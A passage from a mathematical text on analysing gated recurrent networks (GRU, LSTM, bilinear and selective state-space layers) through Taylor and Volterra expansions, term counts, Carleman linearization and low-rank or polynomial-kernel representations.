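$$\sigma(z) = \frac12 + \frac{z}{4} - \frac{z^3}{48} + \dots$$

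For a gate that rests at $s = \sigma(c)$, a deviation $\delta$ of its input gives

$$\sigma(c+\delta) = s + s(1-s)\,\delta + \tfrac12 s(1-s)(1-2s)\,\delta^2 + \tfrac16 s(1-s)(1-6s+6s^2)\,\delta^3 + \dots$$

At $c = 2$, for example, the gate rests at 0.881 and the next three coefficients are 0.105, −0.040 and 0.006.

A gate that receives no signal still lets through a fraction $s$ of the other vector. Because of this constant term, the product of a gate and a signal begins at first order. The second-order term is the gate's slope times its input times the signal. The gate's curvature first contributes at order three, or at order four if the gate rests at one half.

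### The gated recurrent unit

The design from 2014 is the gated recurrent unit (GRU). It has a reset gate $r$, an update gate $z$ and a candidate state $n$:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r h_{t-1} + U_r x_t + b_r), \qquad z_t = \sigma(W_z h_{t-1} + U_z x_t + b_z),$$
$$n_t = \tanh\big(r_t \odot W_n h_{t-1} + U_n x_t\big), \qquad h_t = (1-z_t)\odot n_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The reset gate controls how much of the previous state goes into the candidate. The update gate then mixes the candidate with the previous state, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) compares to a valve that mixes hot and cold water. Sources differ on whether $z$ multiplies the candidate or the previous state. The version above follows *Implicit Distortion and Fertility Models for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder NMT Model* (2016), where a large $z$ preserves the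 previous state.

Set the biases to zero, write $h$ for $h_{t-1}$ and $x$ for $x_t$, and let $\rho = W_r h + U_r x$ and $\zeta = W_z h + U_z x$ be the inputs to the two gates. To first order, each gate is one half plus a quarter of its input. The candidate is then

$$n \approx v + \tfrac14\,\rho \odot (W_n h), \qquad v = U_n x + \tfrac12 W_n h.$$

Substituting this into the last line of the GRU and dropping all products of three or more factors gives

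$$h_t \approx \tfrac12 (v + h) + \tfrac14\, \zeta \odot (h - v) + \tfrac18\, \rho \odot (W_n h).$$

The first term averages the old state and the linear part of the candidate. The product with $\zeta$ adjusts that average, so a unit with positive $\zeta$ keeps more of its old value and takes in less of the candidate. The product with $\rho$ strengthens or weakens what the other units contribute to the candidate. Its coefficient is half that of the $\zeta$ product because the candidate enters the new state with weight one half.

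Both gate inputs contain $h$ and $x$, so multiplying out gives several kinds of product. The term $(U_z x) \odot h$ makes the amount of the old state that the network keeps depend on the current input, and $-(W_z h)\odot(U_n x)$ makes the amount of the current input that it writes depend on the old state. Other terms multiply two entries of the current input or two entries of the old state. The products of old-state entries multiply pairs of earlier inputs.

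For one unit with all weights equal to 1, $h = 0.2$ and $x = 0.4$, the exact new state is 0.301. The linear term gives 0.350, the update-gate product adds −0.045 and the reset-gate product adds 0.015, for a second-order total of 0.320. The third-order terms are $-v^3/6$, from the flattening of tanh, and $-\zeta\rho W_n h/16$, from the two gates acting together. They add −0.025, which brings the approximation to 0.295.

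This expansion counts factors of $h$ as well as of $x$, but $h$ is itself a series in earlier inputs. A global truncation at order two uses only first-order parts inside the products:

$$h^{(2)}_t = \big(\tfrac12 I + \tfrac14 W_n\big) h^{(2)}_{t-1} + \tfrac14\, \zeta^{(1)} \odot \big(h^{(1)}_{t-1} - v^{(1)}\big) + \tfrac18\, \rho^{(1)} \odot \big(W_n h^{(1)}_{t-1}\big).$$

As in the tanh network, the second order obeys the same linear recurrence as the first, with products of lower-order signals driving it.

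The matrix $\tfrac12 I + \tfrac14 W_n$ agrees with the Jacobian that Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026) derive at the zero state in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*. They draw the recurrent weights at random with variance $g^2/N$ for $N$ units, so the eigenvalues of $W_n$ fill a disc of radius $g$. The linear part is then stable up to $g = 2$. In their simulations of untrained networks with zero bias and no input, chaos begins at about the same value. The first-order terms alone therefore predict where the untrained network becomes chaotic, although they don't describe its behaviour after that.

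### The LSTM cell and the length of memory

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) separates a memory cell $c_t$ from the hidden state $h_t$. In the form that Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, use, it has an input gate $i$, a forget gate $f$ and an output gate $o$, each a sigmoid of its own linear function of $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$. The cell and the hidden state are

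$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(\gamma_t), \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

with $\gamma_t = W_c h_{t-1} + U_c x_t + b_c$. Let $\phi$, $\iota$ and $\omega$ be the inputs to the forget, input and output gates. At zero bias, the second-order expansion is

$$c_t \approx \tfrac12 (c_{t-1} + \gamma_t) + \tfrac14\, \phi_t \odot c_{t-1} + \tfrac14\, \iota_t \odot \gamma_t, \qquad h_t \approx \tfrac12 c_t + \tfrac14\, \omega_t \odot c_t.$$

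The product with $\phi$ changes how much old memory the cell keeps, and the product with $\iota$ changes how much new content it adds. In the GRU, one gate controls both, so keeping more old memory means adding less new content. The product with $\omega$ changes the cell's output to the rest of the network, and it affects the cell itself only at the next step, through $h_t$.

At zero bias the cell keeps half of its content at each step, so almost nothing remains after 20 steps. The forget-gate bias changes this. If we ignore what returns to the cell through the hidden state, a cell with forget-gate bias $b_f$ and no input keeps the fraction $\sigma(b_f)$ per step:

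| Forget-gate bias | Kept per step | Kept after 20 steps | Time constant in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000001 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.002 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.079 | 7.9 |
| log 99 ≈ 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.818 | 99.5 |

The original LSTM had no forget gate. According to *Understanding LSTM* (2019), the cell connected to itself with a fixed weight of 1, which preserved its content indefinitely, and the forget gate later replaced that weight so that the network could clear the cell. A positive initial bias keeps the gate near 1, so the cell does not lose information before the network learns what to discard.

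Tallec and Ollivier trace the usual forget-gate bias of 1 or 2 to earlier work and explain why it fails for long memories. To remember for about $T$ steps, a cell needs a forget gate near $1 - 1/T$, which requires a bias of $\log(T-1)$. Their method, chrono initialization, sets $b_f$ to the logarithm of a number drawn uniformly between 1 and $T_{\max}-1$, where $T_{\max}$ is the longest dependency expected, and sets the input-gate bias to $-b_f$. They found that this did much better than standard initialization on most synthetic tasks with long dependencies, such as copying symbols after a delay of 500 or 2,000 steps, and made little difference where short dependencies dominate. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) works out a case with $T_{\max}-1 = 783$, in which a long-range cell keeps at least 97% of its content over 20 steps of zero input.

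The same biases determine the coefficients of the series. Expanding such a network as if its gates rested at one half would give the linear part a memory of one or two steps and leave the rest to higher-order terms. The gate's resting value is $\sigma(b_f)$ at zero state and zero input, but if typical inputs keep the gate at 0.99, an expansion around their mean will have a much longer linear memory. A nonzero candidate bias $b_c$ also moves the fixed point away from zero, and the gates' resting values then depend on that point.

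Longer memory can also destabilize the linear part. With constant biases and $b_c = 0$, the formula of Fioratti and colleagues gives a critical weight scale for the LSTM of $(1-f)/(i\,o)$, evaluated at the resting gates. Raising only the forget-gate bias to 2 lowers this scale from 2 to about 0.48. Also setting the input-gate bias to −2, as chrono initialization would, reduces $i$ to 0.119 and restores the scale to 2. With the same recurrent weights, the linear part of a series expanded around zero may therefore be stable or growing, depending on the biases.

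### Multiplying many gates

When a cell carries information for $k$ steps, the information passes through $k$ forget gates, and its coefficient is their product. Write each gate as a mean value $m$ plus a deviation $\delta_j$. Then

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k} (m + \delta_j) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,k\}} m^{\,k-|S|} \prod_{j \in S} \delta_j.$$

Each of the $k$ gates in the product contributes either its mean or its deviation to a term, so the expansion has $2^k$ terms, or 1,048,576 for $k = 20$. This count is for one unit and one remembered input. Each deviation is itself a function of the state and input at its step.

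Most of these terms multiply many deviations, so they are negligible when the deviations are small and change sign from step to step. Suppose that the mean is 0.88 and the gates alternate between 0.98 and 0.78. The true product over 20 steps is 0.068, and the mean alone gives 0.078. If the gates all stay at 0.98, however, the true product is 0.668, and the approximation improves slowly:

| Deviations per term, at most | Number of terms | Approximate product |
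|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 21 | 0.254 |
| 2 | 211 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 1,351 | 0.574 |
| 4 | 6,196 | 0.637 |

Every gate in this example is only 0.1 away from its mean, so a linear approximation of a single step would look accurate. The error comes from deviations of the same sign compounding over the sequence. Such deviations occur when a trained network holds something in memory, because a gate that preserves a cell's contents has to stay open throughout.

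### Freezing the gates

One can avoid the expansion by leaving each product of gates as a number. Run the network on a sequence, record every gate value, and treat the recorded values as constants. The tanh in the GRU's candidate is still nonlinear, but it can be frozen too, by recording the ratio $s_t = \tanh(u_t)/u_t$ for its input $u_t$ (or 1 where $u_t = 0$). The network becomes a linear recurrence whose matrices change from step to step:

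$$h_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} M_T M_{T-1} \cdots M_{j+1}\, \mathrm{diag}\big((1-z_j)\,s_j\big)\, U_n x_j,$$
$$M_t = \mathrm{diag}(z_t) + \mathrm{diag}\big((1-z_t)\,s_t\,r_t\big)\, W_n.$$

This sum has one term per input and reproduces the recorded state exactly, however strong the interactions are. Elhage and colleagues obtained their linear paths through a transformer in much the same way, by freezing the attention patterns.

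But the coefficients hold only for the recorded sequence, and they do not show what set the gates. Suppose an LSTM cell contains 1, written there by $x_1$, and the second input only controls the forget gate, with $f_2 = \sigma(2 + 2x_2)$. If $x_2 = -1$, the gate is 0.5 and the cell falls to 0.5. Setting $x_2$ to zero would instead leave the cell at 0.88, but the frozen sum attributes the cell's whole value to $x_1$ and so predicts no change.

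The power series includes this effect. Expanding the gate around its bias gives a term in $x_1 x_2$, equal to −0.210 here, and one in $x_1 x_2^2$, equal to −0.160. Together they imply that $x_2$ lowers the cell by 0.370, compared with the true figure of 0.381. Frozen gates are thus a good way to describe where the recorded information travelled. To predict the effect of changing an input that controls a gate, the analyst also needs to know how the gate depends on that input.

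### Recurrences that are already polynomials

Some networks need no Taylor series because their update is a polynomial. Consider

$$h_t = \Big(A + \sum_i x_{t,i} B_i\Big) h_{t-1} + U x_t,$$

where each coordinate of the input has its own matrix $B_i$. Write $B(x)$ for the sum $\sum_i x_i B_i$. Starting from $h_0 = 0$, three steps give

$$h_3 = U x_3 + \big(A + B(x_3)\big) U x_2 + \big(A + B(x_3)\big)\big(A + B(x_2)\big) U x_1.$$

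Multiplying out three steps produces seven terms, and $T$ steps produce $2^T - 1$. The expansion is exact and finite, so convergence is not an issue. The terms without any $B$ are the paths of a linear network. The others are also chains of matrices, but some of their matrices depend on an input. They don't form trees, because each product contains the previous state only once. For the same reason, the degree rises by at most one per step, whereas the second-order GRU update multiplies state entries together and can double the degree at every step.

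No input appears twice in the same term, so the state is a straight-line function of any single input coordinate when all other inputs are held fixed. This is a restriction for continuous signals such as sensor readings, but not for symbols in one-hot form, where the input vector has a 1 in the position of the current symbol and zeros elsewhere. Each symbol then has its own matrix and added vector, as in the network of Foerster and colleagues.

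*Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (Rabusseau, Li and Precup, 2018) studies the purely multiplicative version, $h_t = B(x_t)h_{t-1}$ with a nonzero starting state, called a linear second-order network. Appending a constant 1 to both the input and the state makes the recurrence above a special case of this network. The paper proves that on one-hot sequences these networks compute exactly the same functions as weighted automata with the same number of states. A weighted automaton scores a string by multiplying a starting vector by the matrix for each symbol in order, then applying a set of output weights.

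For inputs with $d$ coordinates and sequences of length $l$, the output of such a network has $d^l$ coefficients. When $d = 10$ and $l = 20$, a network with 50 hidden units generates all $10^{20}$ coefficients from 25,000 recurrent weights. Each coefficient is a product of small matrices, one per step. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, note that physicists call this format a matrix product state. A very long list of terms can therefore have a short exact description even when most of the terms are not small.

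This structure also allows the network to be recovered from its behaviour. The algorithm of Rabusseau and colleagues estimates the coefficients from input–output examples at three sequence lengths, then factorizes the coefficients to obtain the weights. Given enough noise-free examples, it recovers the function with probability one. The hidden coordinates are determined only up to a change of basis, so individual units need not mean anything. In tests on sequences of length six, the method recovered a random five-unit network that an LSTM with 20 units did not learn well. Gradient descent from random starting weights never found a good linear second-order network.

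### Expressive power and its price

In *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) prove that the purely multiplicative network can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed number of states according to the symbols it reads. They represent the machine's state as a one-hot vector and each symbol as a matrix of zeros and ones that maps every state to its successor.

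They then trained several architectures on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols and tested them on sequences of 500. The tasks included adding numbers modulo $m$ and simulating randomly generated machines. In the table, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy:

| Model | Addition mod 2 | Addition mod 25 | Machine, 10 states | Machine, 25 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, full matrices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
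| Bilinear, 2×2 blocks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Bilinear, diagonal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Elman network | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Mamba, 2 layers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The diagonal version fails at most tasks because diagonal matrices commute, so their product is the same whatever the order of the inputs. Addition doesn't depend on order either, but for $m$ above 2 it needs rotations, which 2×2 blocks can represent. A random machine needs matrices that don't commute.

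Parity, or addition modulo 2, shows that low-order approximation can fail despite these successes. If the inputs are coded as +1 and −1, the recurrence $h_t = x_t h_{t-1}$ computes parity, and its expansion is a single term, the product of all the inputs. Every lower-order term is zero, so any truncation discards the whole function. If the inputs are coded as 0 and 1, the recurrence is $h_t = (1 - 2x_t)h_{t-1}$, and its expansion over a sequence of length $T$ has $2^T$ terms with large coefficients that cancel. For a sequence with ten ones, the correct answer is 1, but the terms up to order two sum to 161. The recurrence is easy to understand in both codings, but no short list of low-order terms describes it.

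Every term in the expansion of a purely multiplicative network contains one input from each step. Low-order terms appear only when the inputs are measured from a nonzero operating point, or when the update includes additive terms such as $A h_{t-1}$ and $U x_t$. Ebrahimi and Memisevic found that adding input-dependent terms or a constant bias made no difference to the full bilinear model but harmed a version built from rotations.

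Selective state-space layers, the main component of the Mamba architecture, lie between gated and polynomial networks. Their state follows $h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t$ with output $y_t = C_t h_t$, where the diagonal $\bar A_t$ and the matrices $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the layer's current input but not on the state. The output is a sum with one term for each position $s \le t$, and each term contains the product of the gates $\bar A_k$ from $k = s+1$ to $t$. Each gate depends on one known input, so an analyst can trace its value to that input, at least within a single layer.

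Cohen-Karlik, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *On the Expressivity of Selective State-Space Layers*, replace the exponential in $\bar A_t$ with a polynomial. In the simplest case, one channel with a linear gate, the output after $L$ steps is

$$y_L = \sum_{j=1}^{L} c_j \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{L} x_k\Big)\, x_L\, x_j^2.$$

The paper gives the degree as $L+3$, but counting factors in the $j=1$ term gives $L+2$. Either way, the degree grows with sequence length. One layer of linear attention, a transformer layer without softmax normalization, has degree 3 at any length. A stack of $N$ such layers has degree at most $3^N$, so the number of layers must grow with the logarithm of $L$ to match. On a task that required counting consecutive ones in strings of length 20, one selective layer with two channels reached 84.8% accuracy, and four attention layers with four channels reached 55.8%.

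A layer with a high maximum degree may still be unable to learn some high-degree functions. Mamba failed at parity on long sequences in the table above. Ebrahimi and Memisevic attribute this to its transition matrices, which are diagonal and positive and so cannot flip a sign. The linear gate in the simplified formula has no such constraint.

The polynomial substitution alone reduces accuracy only slightly. On Wikipedia text, Cohen-Karlik and colleagues measured a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 25.73 for a standard Mamba model with 30 million parameters and 26.42 with polynomial gates. Their full simplification also drops an input-dependent scaling of $\bar B_t$, which raises perplexity to 31.12. The polynomial-gate networks used these gates from the start of training, so the result does not imply that replacing the gates of an already trained network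 would raise perplexity as little.

Replacing tanh with a polynomial recurrence thus gives exact coefficients and, with full matrices, a strong ability to track states, but it removes saturation. With one unit, $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.3$, a constant input of 1 multiplies the old state by 1.2 at every step, or by about 83 million after 100 steps. Ebrahimi and Memisevic control this growth by rescaling the state as the network runs, but rescaling leaves the answer unchanged only if the update has no additive terms. The full bilinear model is also large, with 16.8 million recurrent weights for 256 hidden units and 256 input coordinates, compared with about 131,000 for an Elman network of the same size. A factorized version with about a tenth of the weights still simulated machines with 50 states perfectly, while a version half that size scored 0.78 on long sequences.

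## Why the number of terms grows

A tanh network with 512 hidden units and 512 input channels has about half a million weights. If we expand its response to 100 inputs, the third-order part alone has about 22 trillion coefficients. An analyst who wants to use the terms as parts of a circuit has to rank and interpret them, so the size of the expansion matters even when a computer can evaluate it easily.

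The size of the expansion depends on what one counts. The input–output map has one coefficient for each distinct product of inputs. There are more tree terms than distinct products, because a tree term also specifies when and where its inputs combined inside the network. The degree of a polynomial is only the number of factors in its longest product, and it can be huge even for a network that is simple to describe.

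### Distinct products of inputs

Let $N$ be the number of lagged input variables, which is the number of channels times the number of lags. A product of order $p$ is a choice of $p$ of these variables, with repeats allowed and order ignored. There are

$$\binom{N+p-1}{p}$$

such choices. At order two, for example, this gives $N$ squares and $N(N-1)/2$ products of two different variables.

| Order | 1 channel, 100 lags | 512 channels, 100 lags |
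|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 51,200 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 1.3 billion |
| 3 | 171,700 | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 92 million | 2.9 × 10²¹ |

*A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression* (Franz and Schölkopf, 2006) describes the growth as exponential in both the order and the input dimension. For a fixed order, however, the count grows only as a power of the dimension, so doubling the number of lags multiplies the third-order count by about eight. The number of terms in a product of $k$ gates grows faster, as $2^k$, because that expansion keeps every order up to $k$.

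Grouping terms by time step shortens the list. For 100 time steps, the second-order part has 5,050 groups, one for each pair of steps (including a step paired with itself). But with 512 channels, a group for two different steps is a matrix with 262,144 entries, so most of the detail is now inside the groups.

Explaining one output can take far fewer terms than explaining the network's behaviour on all inputs. If the inputs are one-hot symbols, only one channel is nonzero at each step, so a sequence of 100 symbols has at most 5,050 nonzero second-order products.

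### Tree terms

At zero bias, a third-order term arises when three paths meet at one unit, which cubes its incoming signal. The third-order kernel sums over all the times at which the paths could have met. If we list those times separately, each product of inputs splits into several tree terms.

Take one hidden unit, one input channel and 100 lags. Suppose the inputs have lags $k_1 \le k_2 \le k_3$ and meet $j$ steps ago. They can only meet once all three have arrived, so

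$$0 \le j \le k_1 \le k_2 \le k_3 \le 99.$$

Each tree term is thus a choice of four values from 100, with repeats allowed, so there are $\binom{103}{4} = 4{,}421{,}275$ tree terms, or about 26 on average for each of the 171,700 products. In the two-step example from the derivation, the same rule gives five tree terms for four products, because $x_1^3$ can arise at either step.

Higher-order trees can have several vertices, with the output of one vertex becoming a branch of the next. Away from the zero operating point, vertices of every degree from two upwards generally occur, and the number of tree shapes with one to six leaves is then 1, 1, 2, 5, 12 and 33. At zero bias, only vertices of odd degree occur, which reduces the number of shapes to one with three leaves, two with five and five with seven.

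The number of tree shapes grows more slowly than the number of ways to place them in time. Each vertex has its own time, so adding a vertex multiplies the count by roughly the sequence length. For one unit and 100 lags, there are 341,665,830 third-order trees with two vertices, about 77 times as many as with one vertex.

| Order | Distinct products | Tree terms at the zero operating point | Tree terms elsewhere |
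|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 5,050 | 0 | 171,700 |
| 3 | 171,700 | 4,421,275 | 346,087,105 |

At order five, even the zero operating point gives about 320 billion tree terms, or some 3,500 for each product of inputs.

In a network with $n$ units, every vertex can be at any unit, so each vertex multiplies these counts by another factor of $n$. With 512 units and one input channel, the 4.4 million third-order terms at zero bias become 2.3 billion. A tree with two vertices gains a factor of $512^2$. Listing every unit that a signal passes through between vertices would add far more terms, because a single path with lag 9 passes through ten hidden states and has $512^{10}$ possible routes. The matrix power $W^9$ sums these routes, so it makes sense to leave it unexpanded unless the individual routes matter.

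### The degree of an iterated polynomial

Under local truncation with a polynomial of degree $q$, the degree of the expansion can multiply by $q$ at every step, reaching $q^T$ after $T$ steps. For one unit with zero bias, two cubic steps give 12 distinct products of the inputs, while global truncation at order three gives six.

The degree also multiplies from layer to layer in neural networks built directly from Volterra filters. Roheda and Krim (2020), in *Conquering the CNN Over-Parameterization Dilemma*, classify actions in videos with a stack of second-order filters, each applied to the previous one's output. Each layer after the first doubles the degree, so $Z$ layers reach degree $2^Z$, and their eight-layer stack reaches degree 256. The paper instead gives $2^{2^{Z-1}}$, which is correct for one and two layers but gives 16 rather than 8 for three.

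The stack needs far fewer coefficients than a single filter of the same order. A second-order filter on 50 variables has 2,550 coefficients, counting both orderings of each pair. Two such filters in succession have 5,100 and reach order four, while a single fourth-order filter on 50 variables would have about 6.4 million. The same 5,100 numbers determine all of the stack's fourth-order coefficients, so the stack can represent only some fourth-order filters.

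Degree is therefore a poor measure of how complicated a network is. Parity over 100 inputs coded as +1 and −1 is a single term of degree 100, while the third-order part of the 512-unit network has trillions of terms.

### Carleman linearization

Trees are harder to handle than paths because their branches join. In 1932, Torsten Carleman devised a method that removes the joins by enlarging the state. According to *Explicit Error Bounds for Carleman Linearization* (2017), the method turns a nonlinear differential equation with an input into an infinite system in which the only products are between the state and the input. Truncating this system is also a way to compute the Volterra series.

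The method also applies to recurrences. We start from a polynomial update, add products of state variables as new coordinates, and work out how each new coordinate changes in one step. *Fixing Divergence in Carleman Linearization via Analytical Continuation* (2026) points out that many nonlinear systems become polynomial if one adds suitable auxiliary variables. There is no obvious way to do this exactly for a discrete tanh update, so we use the Taylor series of tanh.

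For one unit with zero bias, write $h$ for the old state, $x$ for the current input and $z = wh + ux$. To third order, the new state is $z - z^3/3$. Its square is $z^2$ and its cube is $z^3$, if we drop every product of more than three factors. Multiplying out the powers of $z$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} s_1 \\ s_2 \\ s_3 \end{pmatrix}_{t} =
\begin{pmatrix} w - wu^2x^2 & -w^2ux & -w^3/3 \\ 2wux & w^2 & 0 \\ 3wu^2x^2 & 3w^2ux & w^3 \end{pmatrix}
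\begin{pmatrix} s_1 \\ s_2 \\ s_3 \end{pmatrix}_{t-1}
+ \begin{pmatrix} ux - u^3x^3/3 \\ u^2x^2 \\ u^3x^3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The coordinates $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ stand for $h$, $h^2$ and $h^3$. The recurrence is linear in them, and its matrix depends on the current input. Call the matrix $M(x_t)$ and the added vector $v(x_t)$. Starting from zero, we can unroll the recurrence just as we did for the linear network:

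$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} M(x_t)\,M(x_{t-1})\cdots M(x_{k+1})\,v(x_k).$$

This sum has one chain of matrices per input step, so Carleman linearization recovers path analysis in a larger state space. The joins become matrix entries. The entry $-w^3/3$ turns the three signals carried together in $s_3$ into a single signal in $s_1$. The entry $2wux$ combines a signal already in the state with the current input and puts the pair in $s_2$.

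In the two-step example with $w = 0.5$, $u = 1$ and both inputs equal to 0.4, the coordinates after the first step are 0.3787, 0.16 and 0.064. After the second step, $s_1$ is 0.5190, which is close to the global truncation at order three (0.5173) and the local one (0.5211). The exact state is 0.5299. The expression for $s_1$ contains every term up to order three exactly, plus one fifth-order term. *Volterra model-based control for nonlinear systems via Carleman linearization* (2021) describes the corresponding property for differential equations, where the truncated system has the same Volterra series as the original up to a chosen order.

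Once we truncate the system, its coordinates are no longer exact powers of one another. After the first step, $s_2$ is 0.16, but the square of $s_1$ is 0.143. The untruncated system would keep the coordinates consistent, but it has infinitely many equations because the equation for each power involves higher powers. The usual remedy is to set all powers above a chosen order to zero. *Carleman Linearization of Parabolic PDEs* (2025) notes that, for differential equations, it is not obvious that the infinite system is well posed or that its solution solves the original problem.

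With $n$ units, the new coordinates include products of different units. The lifted state then has

$$\binom{n+p}{p} - 1$$

coordinates up to order $p$. For 512 units this is 131,840 at order two and about 22.6 million at order three. These numbers assume that each product appears once, as in *Carleman Lifting for Nonlinear System Identification with Guaranteed Error Bounds* (2022). The version in *Carleman Linearization of Partial Differential Equations* (2024) keeps both $h_1h_2$ and $h_2h_1$ and has $n + n^2 + \dots + n^p$ coordinates, which would be 262,656 at order two. The repeats make the formulas easier to write but add no information.

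The size of the lifted state doesn't depend on the sequence length. At order two, 131,840 coordinates replace a list of 1.3 billion input products. But the matrix that updates the coordinates has about 17 billion entries, almost all of which are combinations of the original weights.

The new coordinates are also harder to interpret. All but 512 of the 131,840 are squares or products of hidden units, and none of these is a separate component of the network. An experimenter can set $h_1$ to zero, but cannot set $h_1h_2$ to zero while leaving $h_1$ and $h_2$ unchanged. A path through the lifted state therefore helps organise the calculation, but it doesn't correspond to a connection that one could cut.

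The lift is much smaller if the state stays close to a low-dimensional subspace. A ten-dimensional subspace needs only 65 coordinates at order two and 285 at order three. Whether ten dimensions are enough depends on the trained network, and small components outside the subspace may still have an effect later.

In *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks*, Naiman and Azencot (2021) avoid the lift by fitting a matrix to recorded hidden states. The idea comes from Koopman theory, which represents a nonlinear system by a linear operator on functions of its state. They trained a GRU with 256 units to classify film reviews, recorded its states on 64 reviews, and expressed the states along their main directions of variation. They found the matrix that best predicts each state from the one before. Some of its eigenvectors respond to positive words such as "amazing",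 others to negative words such as "waste", and one highlights phrases such as "not bad".

This matrix is small enough to inspect, but the fit uses only the hidden states and discards the inputs. Naiman and Azencot justify this by treating the input sequence as the product of some unknown dynamics. This is a strong assumption for text, since the state so far rarely determines the next word. The eigenvectors may show which directions the network uses, but we can't use the fitted matrix to work out what would happen if an earlier word were different. We can use the Carleman matrix for this because it contains the input explicitly.

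### Symmetry and low rank

The other ways to avoid a long list work directly on the coefficients. The simplest is to use the symmetry of the kernels, which requires no approximation. A third-order kernel with 100 lags then has 171,700 distinct coefficients instead of a million. At high dimension, symmetry reduces the number of coefficients in a kernel of order $p$ by a factor approaching $p!$, which is only six at order three. Franz and Schölkopf give the example of a fifth-order kernel on 256 variables, which has about $10^{12}$ entries and still about $10^{10}$ distinct ones.

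Low-rank methods assume that the coefficients follow a pattern. A second-order kernel for one channel and 100 lags is a symmetric matrix. Its eigenvectors let us write the second-order part as a sum of squares,

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} \gamma_r\,(w_r \cdot x)^2,$$

where $x$ now contains all 100 lagged inputs and each $w_r$ is a vector of weights. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few squares are a good approximation. Higher-order kernels can also be written as sums of powers, but a generic one needs many. Each cube has only $N$ free weights, so a generic cubic polynomial in 100 variables needs at least 1,717 cubes to supply its 171,700 coefficients.

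The third-order part of a tanh network at zero bias has far fewer cubes than a generic polynomial. We can read them off the derivation:

$$y^{(3)}_t = -\frac13 \sum_{i}\sum_{j \ge 0} \big(V W^j\big)_{\cdot i}\,\big(h^{(1)}_{t-j}\big)_i^{3}.$$

Each unit $i$ filters the past inputs linearly, cubes the result and passes it through another linear filter to the output. With 512 units and 100 lags, this gives a sum of 51,200 cubes. A generic cubic polynomial in the same 51,200 input variables would need at least 437 million cubes. This low-rank form is exact and needs no fitting, because tanh acts on each unit separately.

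Engineers call a linear filter followed by a fixed nonlinearity and another linear filter a Wiener–Hammerstein system. The third-order part of the network is thus a set of these systems in parallel, one per unit. Usevich and colleagues work in the opposite direction, recovering the filters and nonlinearities from Volterra kernels. They use gradients of the polynomial, taken at specially chosen inputs, to set up a problem about a three-dimensional array whose rank is the number of parallel branches.

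In a recurrent network, this parallel description is incomplete from order five onward, because a cubed signal can enter another unit's cube at a later step, so the branches interact. Away from the zero operating point, the description is already incomplete at order three, although the second-order part still consists of one squaring branch per unit.

Reducing the rank further than the structure allows can lower accuracy. Roheda and Krim replaced the full second-order kernel in each layer with a sum of $Q$ products of two linear filters. They tested the networks on UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 short videos in 101 action categories. In their network that combines images with motion estimates, replacing the full kernels with $Q = 7$ products reduced the number of parameters from 10.1 to 8.2 million and accuracy from 90.3% to 86.2%.

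### Polynomial kernels

One can also fit a high-order polynomial without ever writing out its coefficients. Franz and Schölkopf use kernel functions, which compare two inputs and are different from Volterra kernels. Their starting point is the identity

$$\phi_p(x)\cdot\phi_p(x') = (x\cdot x')^p,$$

where $\phi_p(x)$ is the vector of all ordered products of $p$ entries of $x$. For example, let $x = (1,2)$, $x' = (3,1)$ and $p = 2$. The products are $(1,2,2,4)$ and $(9,3,3,1)$, whose dot product is 25. The right-hand side gives the same answer by squaring $1\times3 + 2\times1 = 5$. With 256 variables and $p = 5$, the left-hand side would have about a trillion terms, and the right-hand side still needs only one dot product and one power.

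A polynomial fitted this way has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j\,(x_j\cdot x)^p,$$

with one weight $\alpha_j$ for each of the $m$ training inputs $x_j$. Fitting it requires inverting an $m \times m$ matrix, whatever the order. Any single coefficient is still available: the entry for variables $a$, $b$ and $c$ at order three is the sum of $\alpha_j x_{j,a}x_{j,b}x_{j,c}$ over the training inputs. The formula is also a low-rank representation, since it writes the polynomial as $m$ powers of linear functions.

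Franz's group at HTWG Konstanz demonstrated the method on a simulated fifth-order system that acts on image patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The system has about 9.5 billion independent fifth-order coefficients, but its structure became recognizable after 2,500 data points. However, the system applies a single filter to the patch and then a fifth-order nonlinearity to the result, so its fifth-order part is one power of one linear function. This is the easiest possible case for a method that adds up powers.

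In general, 2,500 data points cannot determine billions of coefficients. Many polynomials fit the data equally well, and the kernel method returns the one with the smallest coefficients overall. That polynomial may predict well on inputs similar to the training data even if many of its coefficients are wrong. An analyst who treats a coefficient as evidence of an interaction is relying on this selection rule as well as on the data.

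For sequences, a kernel function can be computed recursively. Suppose we want to compare two scalar sequences by every product that uses each step at most once. There are $2^T$ such products for $T$ steps, counting the empty one, but

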